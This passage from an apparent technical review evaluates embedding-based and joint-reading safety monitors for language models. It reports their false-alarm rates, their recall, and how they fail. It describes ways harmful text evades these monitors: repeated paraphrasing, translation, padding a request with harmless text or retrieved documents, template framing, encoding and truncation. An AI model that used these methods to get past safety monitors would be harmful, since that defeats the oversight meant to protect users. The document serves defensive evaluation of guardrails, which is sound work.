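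*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a study of monitors that use a model's internal vectors, included two classifiers trained on text embeddings among its baselines. At an equal false-alarm rate, a logistic regression caught 32.7% of the harm and a small neural network caught 34.9%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5%, 5 to 7 points more. Llama Guard 3 also caught about 7 points more than a baseline that counted the target model's own refusals as flags, while the embedding classifiers did roughly the same as that baseline. But Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters and its own large training set, and the comparison can't separate those advantages from the benefit of reading the full text.

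Changing the embedding model can shift results by at least as much as any of these gaps. For *LionGuard 2* (2025), a multilingual moderation system, the developers trained the same classifier on six sets of embeddings. Embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large performed best, with an F1 score up to 20% higher than the next best. The developers warn that the ranking may differ in other domains. A company that gets poor results with one embedding model has therefore learned little about embedding classifiers in general.

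### Harmless texts with alarming words

Someone asking whether it breaks a particular article of the criminal code to post radical slogans on a foreign website uses many of the same words as someone who wants to break that article. Such texts are a hard test for any monitor, and they should be hardest for embedding similarity, which rates texts on the same subject as similar.

Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, built a test from Chinese legal and compliance questions. It has 238 harmless questions full of sensitive terms and 369 real violations, none of which overlap with the training texts. Chen compared an 8-billion-parameter bi-encoder, CLM-8B, with a 322-million-parameter cross-encoder, Laya-322M, and tested each model as released and after training on the task. Chen trained the bi-encoder in two settings, one chosen to avoid false positives and one for the best accuracy. The table shows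 the results, with the bi-encoder's recall calculated from Chen's accuracy and false-positive counts.

| | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder, as released | 90.3% | 99.5% |
| Cross-encoder, as released | 35.7% | 84.6% |
| Bi-encoder, trained to avoid false positives | 0.0% | 97.3% |
| Bi-encoder, trained for accuracy | 1.7% | 99.2% |
| Cross-encoder, trained | 0.4% | 98.4% |

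The false-positive rates, 90% for the untrained bi-encoder and 36% for the cross-encoder, considerably overstate the difference between the two methods. The bi-encoder flagged 582 of the 607 texts, so its threshold was clearly wrong for this data. Joint reading still did better when measured by the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The cross-encoder scored 0.827 and the bi-encoder 0.694.

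Chen attributes the bi-encoder's false alarms to the lack of attention between the alarming words and the words that mark the text as an enquiry. That can't be the whole explanation, because both kinds of words are in the user's prompt, which the bi-encoder processes in one piece, separately from the safety criterion. The two models also differ in base model and original training, and either difference could account for part of the gap. The bi-encoder is 25 times larger than the other model, but that would normally favour it.

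Joint reading alone did not solve the problem either. The untrained cross-encoder flagged more than a third of the harmless questions. When Chen kept the alarming words and varied the words that signal an enquiry, its risk score stayed above 0.88. After training, harmless enquiries scored 0.003 and attacks 0.992.

Training made a far bigger difference than the choice between embedding similarity and joint scoring. Training the bi-encoder took less than four seconds because Chen froze the 8-billion-parameter base model and trained only the small layers that turn its output into the final vectors. A much simpler classifier, built from word statistics and decision trees, caught 96.2% of the violations and flagged 5.9% of the harmless questions after training on the same task. It beat both untrained neural models by a wide margin, even though it does not model context the way a transformer does.

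Once trained, the two neural models perform too similarly to distinguish on a test this small. It has 238 harmless questions, so a single false alarm changes the false-positive rate by 0.42 percentage points, and a model with no false alarms could still have an underlying rate of up to about 1.6%.

Chen also tried both models on 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese, of which 694 were unsafe. After training on the legal texts alone, the bi-encoder flagged 40.8% of the safe questions and the cross-encoder 27.0%. Adding 458 general examples to the training data lowered these rates to 24.8% and 19.8%. With the added examples, Chen's accuracy figures imply that the cross-encoder also caught fewer of the unsafe questions, about 34% against 42%. Neither model was much use here, since the bi-encoder's accuracy was 64.1% and the cross-encoder's 65.1%, while a monitor that never flagged anything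 would have scored 67%.

Large guard models also make this kind of mistake, though less often. XSTest, a set of English prompts, includes 250 harmless ones chosen because they sound dangerous. Chen cites published results in which WildGuard flagged 18 of them, or 7.2%.

Adding harmless entries to an exemplar bank can quickly fix some false alarms. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), a system that combines exemplar search with a classifier, wrongly flagged prompts with technical terms such as "bomb calorimeter", a laboratory instrument that measures the heat given off by burning. Its developers added the seven false positives from their test to the bank's harmless entries. This fixes those prompts and probably close variants, but not other technical terms that sound like weapons. *Sentra-Guard* also reports perfect separation of harmful and harmless prompts on its test data, which suggests that the data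 was easy, so real traffic would probably produce far more false alarms.

### Similarity without training

Chua and colleagues' baselines show how far plain cosine similarity falls behind, and also how misleading a single recall figure can be:

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Vote with six stored examples | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
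| ColBERT, not trained on the task | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Cross-encoder, not trained on the task | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Bi-encoder, trained | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cross-encoder, trained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Cosine similarity has the worst recall of the six methods, while the untrained cross-encoder has nearly as good recall as the trained models. But cosine similarity has a larger area under the ROC curve than the untrained cross-encoder. The rankings differ because of the thresholds used for the two methods. If half of the pairs were off-topic, the recall and precision figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1% for cosine similarity and about 82% for the untrained cross-encoder. With a lower threshold, cosine similarity would have caught many more off-topic prompts but raised more false alarms.

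The untrained cross-encoder probably did badly because it had originally learned to score whether two sentences mean the same thing. A chatbot's instructions rarely mean the same thing as a user's request, even when the request is on topic. Training the cross-encoder to judge whether requests are on topic raised its area under the curve from 0.73 to 0.99, the same as the trained bi-encoder's to two decimal places.

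A capable general model can perform well without training on the task. GPT-4o mini, which received only a written instruction to judge whether the prompt was relevant, had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.95, but it is much larger than the other models in the table and costs more to run.

Six examples are very few for a vote. Galinkin and Sablotny's nearest-neighbour filter, which had a far larger bank of examples, nearly tied with a trained network. kNNGuard's bank is between the two in size, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. It is useful here because it runs both an ordinary embedding vote and a form of joint reading side by side.

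Both parts of kNNGuard score a text x in the same way. They find the 13 nearest of the 100 stored examples and compute a weighted share of harmful ones:

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (1 − cos(x, eᵢ))

Here yᵢ is 1 if example i is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and closer examples count for more. The embedding part uses vectors from a small sentence encoder. The activation part adds an instruction describing the task before the text, runs both through an unmodified language model that has not been trained as a guard, and takes the last token's internal vector at nine layers. It gives more weight to the layers that best separate the two halves of the bank.

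kNNGuard then combines the two scores according to how far each lies from 0.5. If one is further away by more than 0.1, it decides alone. With an activation score of 0.9 and an embedding score of 0.3, the distances are 0.4 and 0.2, so the final score is 0.9. If the distances are closer than that, kNNGuard blends the scores.

According to Mindgard, the combined version of kNNGuard had an average F1 of 87.4% across six domains, against 82.7% for NVIDIA's Nemotron Topic Guard and 79.2% for its Safety Guard, each measured on the domains relevant to it. However, three of the six domains test staying on topic, where kNNGuard scored 99.1%, 99.3% and 95.3%. If 87.4% is a plain average, the other three domains (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) average about 77%. That is slightly below the Safety Guard's 79.2%, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same tests. The overall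 average therefore overstates how well kNNGuard detects harm, but scoring close to a fine-tuned guard is still a good result for a method that uses 100 examples and no training.

Ronchetti measured the activation and embedding parts of kNNGuard separately, whereas Mindgard's averages don't show how much each part contributes. The tests used harmful and harmless prompts from Aegis 2.0 and two language models of about 4 billion parameters. On prompts of up to 256 tokens, the activation part had an area under the ROC curve of 0.777 with one model and 0.706 with the other, and adding the embedding part raised these to 0.810 and 0.746. On longer prompts, the embedding part did better alone. The next table gives averages over the two models.

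| Prompt length and bank | Activations | Embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 257 to 1,000 tokens, bank of short prompts | 0.682 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| 257 to 1,000 tokens, separate banks by length | 0.782 | 0.874 | 0.870 |
| Over 1,000 tokens, bank of short prompts | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Over 1,000 tokens, separate banks by length | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |

In every row, a small sentence encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens outperforms the internal vectors of a much larger language model that reads the whole prompt. Ronchetti's explanation is that the harmful subject is visible throughout these prompts, so a monitor can do well by recognising it from any part of the text. On one of the language models' test sets, embeddings of the first, middle and last stretch of each long prompt scored 0.827, 0.834 and 0.808. The last token's vector, however, has to summarise thousands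 of tokens, and it drifts as texts get longer. Scoring the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised the activation part from 0.722 to 0.828 on the longest prompts, which is still below the embeddings.

The embedding model itself can also be trained, without changing how the bank is searched. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok used labelled examples to train embedding models for video moderation, so that videos with the same label get similar vectors. In live experiments, the retrieval system increased the rate of moderation actions by 10.32% and reduced operating costs by more than 80%. TikTok designed it to work alongside its classifiers, for new trends and urgent cases, so these figures don't show that it would detect more than a classifier on the same videos.

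### Where joint reading keeps its lead

Ronchetti's other task, detecting answers that a source passage doesn't support, gave the opposite result. On inputs short enough for the embedding model to read in full, the embedding part had an area under the ROC curve of 0.513 to 0.523, which is close to guessing, while the activation part reached 0.992 to 0.995. If a passage gives a company's founding year as 1912 and the answer gives 1921, the answer has the same subject and nearly all the same words as a correct one, so the two embeddings will be almost identical. Only a model that compares the answer with the passage can detect the error. The near-perfect activation score may be partly due to the data, because the short bank came from one of the test's source collections. But a longer embedding input and a newer embedding model did not raise the embedding part's score much above chance.

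The same thing happens in entity matching, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same product or person. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) compares both methods on language models of three sizes. The bi-encoder had an average F1 of 72.5 with 0.6 billion parameters, 79.0 with 4 billion and 81.5 with 8 billion. The cross-encoder scored 83.0, 84.1 and 84.1 at the same sizes. The gap therefore narrows from 10.5 points to 2.6 as the models grow, but using a larger model is an inefficient way to narrow it, since the smallest cross-encoder still scores higher than a bi-encoder 13 times its size.

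Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaEncoder*, ran the most thorough matched test so far, though on general decisions rather than safety. They adapted language models of six sizes into bi-encoders and cross-encoders, trained them on 10 million pairs, and tested them on 14,000 multiple-choice questions. The cross-encoder was the most accurate at every size. The bi-encoder improved on all three datasets they checked when the request listed the possible answers, because the model could then use the options when computing the request's vector. For a monitor, this would mean putting the policy categories before the message and embedding them together.

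Accuracy also depends on how the stored options are worded. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the final version of the bi-encoder answered 83.2% of questions correctly when each stored vector represented the text of an answer, and 47.6% when it represented only the answer's letter. A monitor that stores vectors for its policy categories should therefore embed a description of each category, because a short code contains little meaning to compare.

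Joint reading doesn't always beat comparing embeddings, even on pairs of sentences. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) predicted that cross-encoders would beat bi-encoders built on the same base models, but found mixed results. With MiniLM-L6, a small base model, the bi-encoder did much better in both German and English. With other base models, the two methods tied or the cross-encoder did better in one language. Questionnaire items are short and fairly simple, so pooling may lose little detail.

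Both methods are also limited because they score a text in a single pass, without reasoning first. Cheng and colleagues tested an early version of their bi-encoder on questions that combine images and text. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 71% when they gave it written reasoning along with each question, and to 68% when they removed the final answer from that reasoning. The language model they built it from improved from 49% to 72% when it could reason before answering. So when recognizing harm takes several steps of inference, switching from a single-pass monitor to a guard model that writes out its reasoning may improve detection more than switching from a bi-encoder to a cross-encoder.

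## How much harmful text is missed when the wording changes?

Both methods can miss a harmful text after its wording changes. An embedding filter catches the new text only if its vector stays close to a stored one, so it misses the most when harmless material surrounds the request or when the bank of stored examples contains nothing similar. A joint model that reads a policy doesn't compare the text with stored examples, but guard models still change their verdicts on ordinary paraphrases. None of the studies cited here measures both methods on the same paraphrases at the same false-positive rate, so they don't show which method misses more harmful text.

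### The same meaning in other words

A good encoder gives a paraphrase a vector close to the original's, because its training rewarded similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings. The filter is therefore most likely to miss a paraphrase when the original scored only just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a text that scored 0.95 can lose 0.2 and the filter will still flag it, while a text that scored 0.75 can lose only 0.05.

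Some of what a joint model learns from examples is tied to particular words, although such a model could in principle ignore wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example with two harmless refusals. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The word "unsafe" probably caused the lower score.

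Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on replies generated from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. A small language model rephrased each reply several times, then discarded the versions it judged to have changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos took the replies that a guard had confidently classified as unsafe (a score of 0.25 or less) and counted how many had at least one paraphrase that the same guard classified as safe. They repeated the test with four unusual styles, including legal and archaic English, both before and after retraining the guards to give paraphrases similar scores.

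| Guard model | Ordinary paraphrases | Unusual styles | Unusual styles, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 58% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 75% | 85% | 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 36% | 27% | 17% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 39% | 42% | 18% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 53% | 55% | 25% |

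These figures count a reply if the verdict changes on even one of its paraphrases, so they are not miss rates for ordinary traffic. If each reply had ten paraphrases and each paraphrase had an independent 6.7% chance of being missed, half of the replies would have at least one missed paraphrase. The 50% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can keep rewording until something works, while the 6.7% is closer for users who happen to phrase things differently.

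The samples also seem to be small. The unrounded figures of 35.71%, 38.9% and 53.12% match 5 of 14, 7 of 18 and 17 of 32, so the differences between guards may be mostly chance. Some of the changed verdicts may also be correct, because the filter sometimes accepted paraphrases that changed the meaning. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", a narrower instruction, and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. On a standard set of sentence pairs, 64% of the pairs the filtering model accepted had nearly the same meaning, or 92% with a much stricter cut-off. The error is probably smaller for machine-made paraphrases, because most of those presumably keep the meaning, whereas only about a quarter of the pairs in the standard set were equivalent.

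Retraining helped a good deal, and it needed no new human labels because it only taught the guards to give all versions of a reply the same score. When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the target, the guards drifted towards calling everything safe and became less accurate on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels. They got better results by lowering the target whenever a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest. On ordinary paraphrases, the share of confidently unsafe replies whose verdict changed fell to an average of 10% for the three larger guards and 7% for the smaller ones.

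Part of this gain may come from the guards flagging more text of every kind. Of the replies that a guard had classified as safe with high confidence, fewer than 1% had an ordinary paraphrase that it classified as unsafe. For rewrites in the unusual styles, the share was between 6% and 49% before retraining, and it rose after retraining for three of the six guards.

Embedding classifiers have not been tested as directly. Ahmed and colleagues tested their embedding classifier, Reflex-Guard, on a set that includes reworded text. They expanded 100 harmful instructions into 800 by replacing words with synonyms and by translating the text into another language and back. But they report only one recall figure, 95.9%, for the whole test set, and list paraphrase attacks as future work. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, trained and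 tested their classifier on a single English dataset with no reworded texts.

The closest thing to a shared test is older and concerns leaked exam questions rather than harm. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to detect reworded exam questions in training data: looking for a shared run of ten words, embedding similarity with a threshold of 0.5, and an embedding search whose best matches go to a strong language model, which judges whether the two questions are the same. For each of three school and university subjects, the test used 100 pairs of an original question and its rewording, and 100 random pairs. The scores below are F1.

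| Method | Algebra, reworded | Algebra, in Chinese | Sociology, reworded | Sociology, in Chinese | US history, reworded | US history, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, no multilingual training | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Search, then judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

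Word matching found nothing, which is why keyword lists make poor monitors. Embeddings handled rewording about as well as the judge in algebra and sociology, but clearly worse in US history. The multilingual encoder's score of 0.111 in US history may be an error, because the same encoder scored 0.985 on the Chinese versions. The judge was the only method that did well in every subject and language, though its best scores were no higher than those of the embeddings.

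These results have two limitations as evidence about safety monitors. Yang and colleagues fixed the similarity threshold and let the false-positive rate vary, and the embedding methods raised some false alarms. The researchers also scored prepared pairs, so the results don't show how often the search would fail to pass the right match to the judge.

### Translation

An encoder that wasn't trained on a language extracts almost no meaning from text in that language, so the text's vector can be far from that of an exemplar with the same meaning. The scores in the table correspond to finding fewer than 20 of 100 translated questions in algebra, at most 2 of 100 in sociology and none in history. Multilingual encoders are trained to give translations similar vectors, and using them restored nearly all of the lost detection.

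The owner of a bank can also store translations of its exemplars. A bank of 1,000 exemplars, each stored in 20 languages, takes up only about 31 MB with 384-dimensional vectors. But translations help only in languages the encoder can represent, and each one adds false alarms.

The effect is the reverse for a filter built on allowed texts. *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026) tests filters for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. The filters are meant to refuse unrelated questions before they reach the chatbot's language model, to save the cost of running it. The simplest filter averages the embeddings of 86 genuine questions into one vector, called the centroid, and refuses any query whose cosine similarity to it is below a threshold. The paper compares this filter with an embedding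 classifier, a support vector machine trained on the same 86 questions and 86 unrelated ones.

Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 unrelated queries into English and ran them through both filters with five encoders. The centroid filter refused between 79% and 100% of them, and the classifier between 97% and 100%. These refusals are limited evidence of language skill, because an English query differs from 86 Japanese questions whatever it asks, and an encoder trained only on Japanese refused all 34. The study didn't test export-control questions in English, which the filters might also have refused. A filter built on harmful examples would let a text through if it were unfamiliar in the same way.

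Reflex-Guard's test has a similar problem because its 800 Bengali prompts are all harmful and its harmless prompts all came from an English collection. Ahmed and colleagues used an English encoder, and the classifier caught about 87% of the Bengali prompts even if all of its roughly 105 misses were in Bengali. But it could have flagged them just because they looked unlike the harmless prompts. Ruling that out would require a test with harmless Bengali prompts.

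Joint models handle translated text less well the rarer its language is in their training data. Both compact versions of GLiNER Guard scored lower on the multilingual PolyGuard test than on Aegis 2.0, by 11 points for the bi-encoder and 14 for the joint version, though the two tests differ in more than language.

### A harmful request inside a harmless text

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, so harmless tokens pull the vector away from the exemplar. Suppose the exemplar and the tokens of a harmful passage all point in the direction (1, 0), and harmless tokens point in the direction (0, 1). If a share a of the text is harmful, the average is (a, 1 − a), and its similarity to the exemplar is:

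cos = a / √(a² + (1 − a)²)

| Harmful share of the text | Pooled vector | Similarity to the exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 75% | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.95 |
| 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| 25% | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.32 |
| 10% | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.11 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the filter stops flagging the text once slightly more than half of it is harmless. Real encoders don't follow this calculation exactly, since they adjust each token to its context and don't all average the token vectors. Unrelated texts also rarely score 0. If harmless material scored 0.5 against the exemplar, the text with a 25% harmful share would score 0.69 instead of 0.32, but the owner would also need a higher threshold to avoid flagging harmless texts.

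Splitting the text into windows limits the dilution. In this model, a 1,000-token text with a 100-token harmful passage scores 0.11 when embedded whole. With 256-token windows that overlap by 64 tokens, the best window contains at least 82 tokens of the passage and scores between 0.43 and 0.54, which is still too low. A 128-token window that contains the whole passage scores 0.96. However, smaller windows require more passes and create more chances for a false alarm. If each window independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt with 33 windows has a 3.2% chance of at least one.

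Rzepka and colleagues measured the opposite effect. They put one to five random export-control terms in front of each unrelated query, which should pull its vector towards the allowed topic. The table shows the share of 336 such queries that each filter still refused.

| Encoder | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | Classifier, 1 term | Classifier, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, Japanese and English | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
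| BERT, Japanese | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |

They conclude that the centroid resists added keywords better than the classifier does. That is true of only one encoder in the table, the last. With the other four, the classifier refused more queries at every number of added terms. (On a smaller set of 34 queries, the centroid also came out ahead with the Japanese BERT, but only after four or five terms.)

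Rzepka and colleagues explain the last encoder's result by suggesting that genuine questions form a tight cluster, so any added text, even on topic, pushes a query further out. This is reasonable, but an overly strict threshold would also produce refusals near 100%. They used all 86 genuine questions to build the filter, so they had none left to measure how often it refuses a new genuine question. The encoder also took about ten times as long to run as Sentence-BERT, which matters for a filter meant to save money.

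Harmless framing can hide a harmful request even from a trained embedding classifier. Ahmed and colleagues tested one such classifier, Reflex-Guard, on 60 harmful requests that had been broken up and placed in harmless-looking templates. At its default threshold of 0.25, it caught none of them. It also caught only 7 of 100 encoded requests, but caught all 100 when a preprocessing step decoded them.

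In joint scoring, a model can be trained to give a short harmful passage most of the attention weight, however much text surrounds it. The surrounding text can still change the score, and sometimes it should, as when a news report quotes a threat. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests this effect directly by giving a guard the same harmful query with and without retrieved documents, which a chatbot looks up to help it answer, and counting how often the verdict changes. Because every query is harmful, each change from "unsafe" to "safe" is a miss caused by the added documents.

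Ronchetti's tests of kNNGuard suggest that length alone may also weaken a joint model. Embeddings did better on the long prompts in those tests, but those prompts were harmful throughout. A long document with one harmful paragraph would be much harder for embeddings.

### Kinds of harm that the bank lacks

A nearest-neighbour filter has no exemplar near a new kind of harm, though it may flag the text by chance if the topic or phrasing resembles something in its bank. An embedding classifier has a somewhat better chance, since it may have learned a direction that several kinds of harm share. A guard given a written policy can cover the new kind if the policy describes it. A guard with only a learned policy depends on its training examples, much as the classifier does.

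Tests on outside datasets show how much changes in wording can matter. The best random forest that Galinkin and Sablotny trained missed 22% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.9% on test prompts from the same collections as the training data. They then tested two forests and PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta that reads the full text, on two public datasets from outside those collections.

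| Monitor | ToxicChat, missed | ToxicChat, false positives | JailbreakHub, missed | JailbreakHub, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest on Snowflake embeddings | 81.3% | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Forest on NVIDIA embeddings | 29.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| PromptGuard | 18.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 50.7% |

The better monitor depended on the dataset, so choosing one from results on a single dataset would mean choosing the wrong one for the other. On ToxicChat, PromptGuard did better than the NVIDIA forest on both measures. On JailbreakHub, the Snowflake forest did better than PromptGuard on both and had far fewer false positives, though it had an advantage because its training data came from the same researchers as JailbreakHub.

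A high miss rate can also be due partly to the choice of threshold. The Snowflake forest missed far more of ToxicChat than the NVIDIA forest did, but it also flagged only about a twentieth as many harmless prompts. A threshold that flagged more prompts would have caught some of the missed jailbreaks, though the published figures aren't enough to work out how many.

Guard models also lose recall on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared prompts from public benchmarks with 145 prompts written for the study, many of which presented the request as business or research. The guard models detected 54% to 91% of the public prompts and 3% to 50% of the new ones. The new prompts may be harder, the guards' developers may have trained on the public ones, or both. In any of these cases, recall on a well-known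 benchmark is a poor guide to recall on new attacks. Chua and colleagues' bi-encoder had high recall on outside benchmarks, but it was detecting off-topic requests, so its results don't contradict this.

### How bank size and the threshold work together

Adding exemplars has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. The filter catches more rewordings but also flags more harmless texts, so the number of exemplars and the threshold have to be set together.

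Suppose that each exemplar wrongly matches one harmless text in 100,000, and that these matches are independent. A bank of M exemplars then has this false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴹ

If each exemplar independently has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly matching a harmless text, a filter with 1,000 exemplars wrongly flags about 1% of harmless texts, and a filter with 10,000 flags about 9.5%. To get back to 1% with the larger bank, the owner must raise the similarity threshold until each exemplar wrongly matches only one text in a million. Each exemplar then matches a narrower range of texts, so the filter misses some paraphrases it used to catch, and its recall on the harms it already covered can fall.

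Fifty near-copies of one attack in the bank flag largely the same texts, so they add few false alarms but also little recall. One exemplar of a kind of harm missing from the bank may add more recall than all fifty, so the number of entries is a poor measure of coverage. A better test is to remove all exemplars of one kind of harm, measure how many texts of that kind the filter still catches, and repeat this for every kind.

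A single threshold may not suit every subject. Yang and colleagues found that the similarities between different questions within each subject varied widely. A threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 produced many false matches in algebra. A safety monitor whose bank covers both weapons and self-harm could have the same problem. The owner can set a separate threshold for each category if there are enough harmless texts on that subject to set it.

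Embedding distance may not separate some harmful texts from harmless ones. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, embedded 467,057 prompts with three models and projected the vectors onto two dimensions. The harmful and harmless prompts overlapped, with no clear boundary. One of the projections kept only about a quarter of the variation, so the full vectors may separate the prompts better than the plots do.

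Their best classifier, a random forest, has a reported recall of 0.87 but an area under the ROC curve of 0.76. These figures are consistent if both come from yes-or-no verdicts and the recall is an average over harmful and harmless prompts. In that case, the classifier caught only about 57% of the harmful prompts. The test prompts also came from the same sources as the training prompts, so recall on new attacks would probably be lower.

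Reflex-Guard compares a vote of the five nearest neighbours with trained classifiers on the same embeddings. The vote caught 86.0% of harmful prompts, and the best classifier caught 95.9%. Judging by their precision, the vote had a false-positive rate of about 4% and the classifier about 6%, so part of the gap comes from the vote's stricter cut-off. If all five neighbours count equally, the vote's score moves in steps of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.25 requires at least two of the five to be harmful. The classifier still has a larger area under the ROC curve, at 0.990 compared with 0.969.

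Ahmed and colleagues propose lowering the threshold to 0.03 when a prompt looks like one of the templates that defeated the classifier. They report that this caught all 60 of those requests with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts, which is inconsistent with their other results. At the much higher threshold of 0.25, the classifier's precision of 95.2% implies about 120 false alarms on the same harmless prompts, and lowering the threshold cannot reduce that number. We therefore don't know how many false alarms the proposed method would cause.

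A sounder procedure is to first score a large sample of harmless traffic, set the threshold where the false-positive rate is acceptable, and then measure recall on reworded, translated and diluted texts that were not used to build the bank. The owner has to repeat this whenever the bank grows.

### Does one new example close the gap?

When the filter misses a new attack, the number of variants covered by the exemplar added in response matters more than how quickly it can be added. Supporters of exemplar banks correctly point out that adding an attack to the bank takes seconds once someone notices it, while retraining a guard takes hours.

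Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well several defences learn from a few examples. They used six families of jailbreak, each with one version for the defence to learn from and a variant that it never saw. The defences included a logistic regression on embeddings and Llama Guard 2, fine-tuned on the new examples. A language model also wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each observed attack, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defences could train on these too. The researchers measured attack success, the share of attempts that got past the defence and drew a harmful answer from the model behind it. This differs from the miss rate, because the model refuses some of the attacks that the defence lets through.

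After training on one example from each family plus the imitations, the fine-tuned guard cut attack success by 99.6% on the familiar versions and 93.6% on the unseen variants. The embedding classifier also improved, but it lost considerably more of its protection on the unseen variants. We would expect this if a new example mainly protects against attacks similar to it.

The imitations account for much of the guard's success. Average attack success across familiar and unseen versions was 12% when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations. The same imitations only about halved attack success for the embedding classifier. Generating imitations therefore helped both methods but didn't eliminate the difference between them.

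Embedding 1,000 imitations takes about 35 seconds at the speed Ahmed and colleagues measured, but a 70-billion-parameter model first has to write them, so the whole update can't be done in seconds. Updating this way is still faster than writing the imitations and fine-tuning a guard on them.

Peng and colleagues' comparison used a classifier on embeddings, and a nearest-neighbour filter might do better or worse. They adjusted only the fine-tuned guard's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, so the defences didn't all have the same false-positive rate. The guard was also trained on harmless prompts from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations they used to measure refusals, which probably helped it on that measure.

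Another of their defences uses embeddings to find the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt and places them in the guard model's input as examples. The guard can then compare the prompt with the examples word by word, and adding an attack only requires storing one more vector, with no retraining. This defence's performance dropped less on unseen variants than the embedding classifier's did, but it stopped fewer attacks than the fine-tuned guard. It also requires running the guard model on every prompt, with five extra texts in the input each time.

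## Can texts with different meanings get nearly the same embedding?

Texts with different meanings can get nearly the same embedding by accident, because an encoder doesn't keep every detail of a text, and attackers can also make this happen on purpose. If two texts have the same embedding, a monitor that uses only the embedding must give them the same verdict, whatever its bank, threshold or classifier. A joint model doesn't have this weakness, although attackers have fooled joint models too.

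### Details that the vector loses

Some texts with different meanings get exactly the same embedding. An encoder that cuts off its input after 256 tokens gives the same vector to any two texts that share their first 256 tokens, even if one of them contains a harmful request after that point.

Near-collisions are more common, and lack of space is rarely the reason for them. A vector of 384 numbers at 4 bytes each holds 12,288 bits, enough in principle to record about 800 tokens word for word. Encoders lose details mainly because their training doesn't reward keeping them. In *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, a survey of search systems, Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) write that such a model "learns to distinguish only what it is explicitly forced to differentiate". If the non-matching texts in training are random, nearly all of them are about a different subject, so the encoder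 can do well by recognising the subject alone. It learns finer distinctions only from non-matching texts that share many words with the anchor.

Negation is the best-studied example. "Mix bleach with ammonia" and "Never mix bleach with ammonia" give opposite advice but differ by one word. Suppose a sentence's embedding is the average of its 19 token vectors, each of length 1, and that average has length 0.8. Adding one more token moves the average by at most (1 + 0.8) / 20 = 0.09. If the other token vectors stay the same, the cosine between the old and new embeddings is at least 0.99, whatever the added token means. In a transformer the other vectors do change, because attention lets "never" affect how the model represents "mix". The embedding can reflect the negation, but only if training rewarded the encoder for separating such sentences.

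Swapped roles cause a similar problem. "The guard threatened the prisoner" and "The prisoner threatened the guard" contain the same words, so averaging GloVe vectors, which ignore context, gives exactly the same vector for both. A transformer uses word order and produces two different vectors, but they may still be very close.

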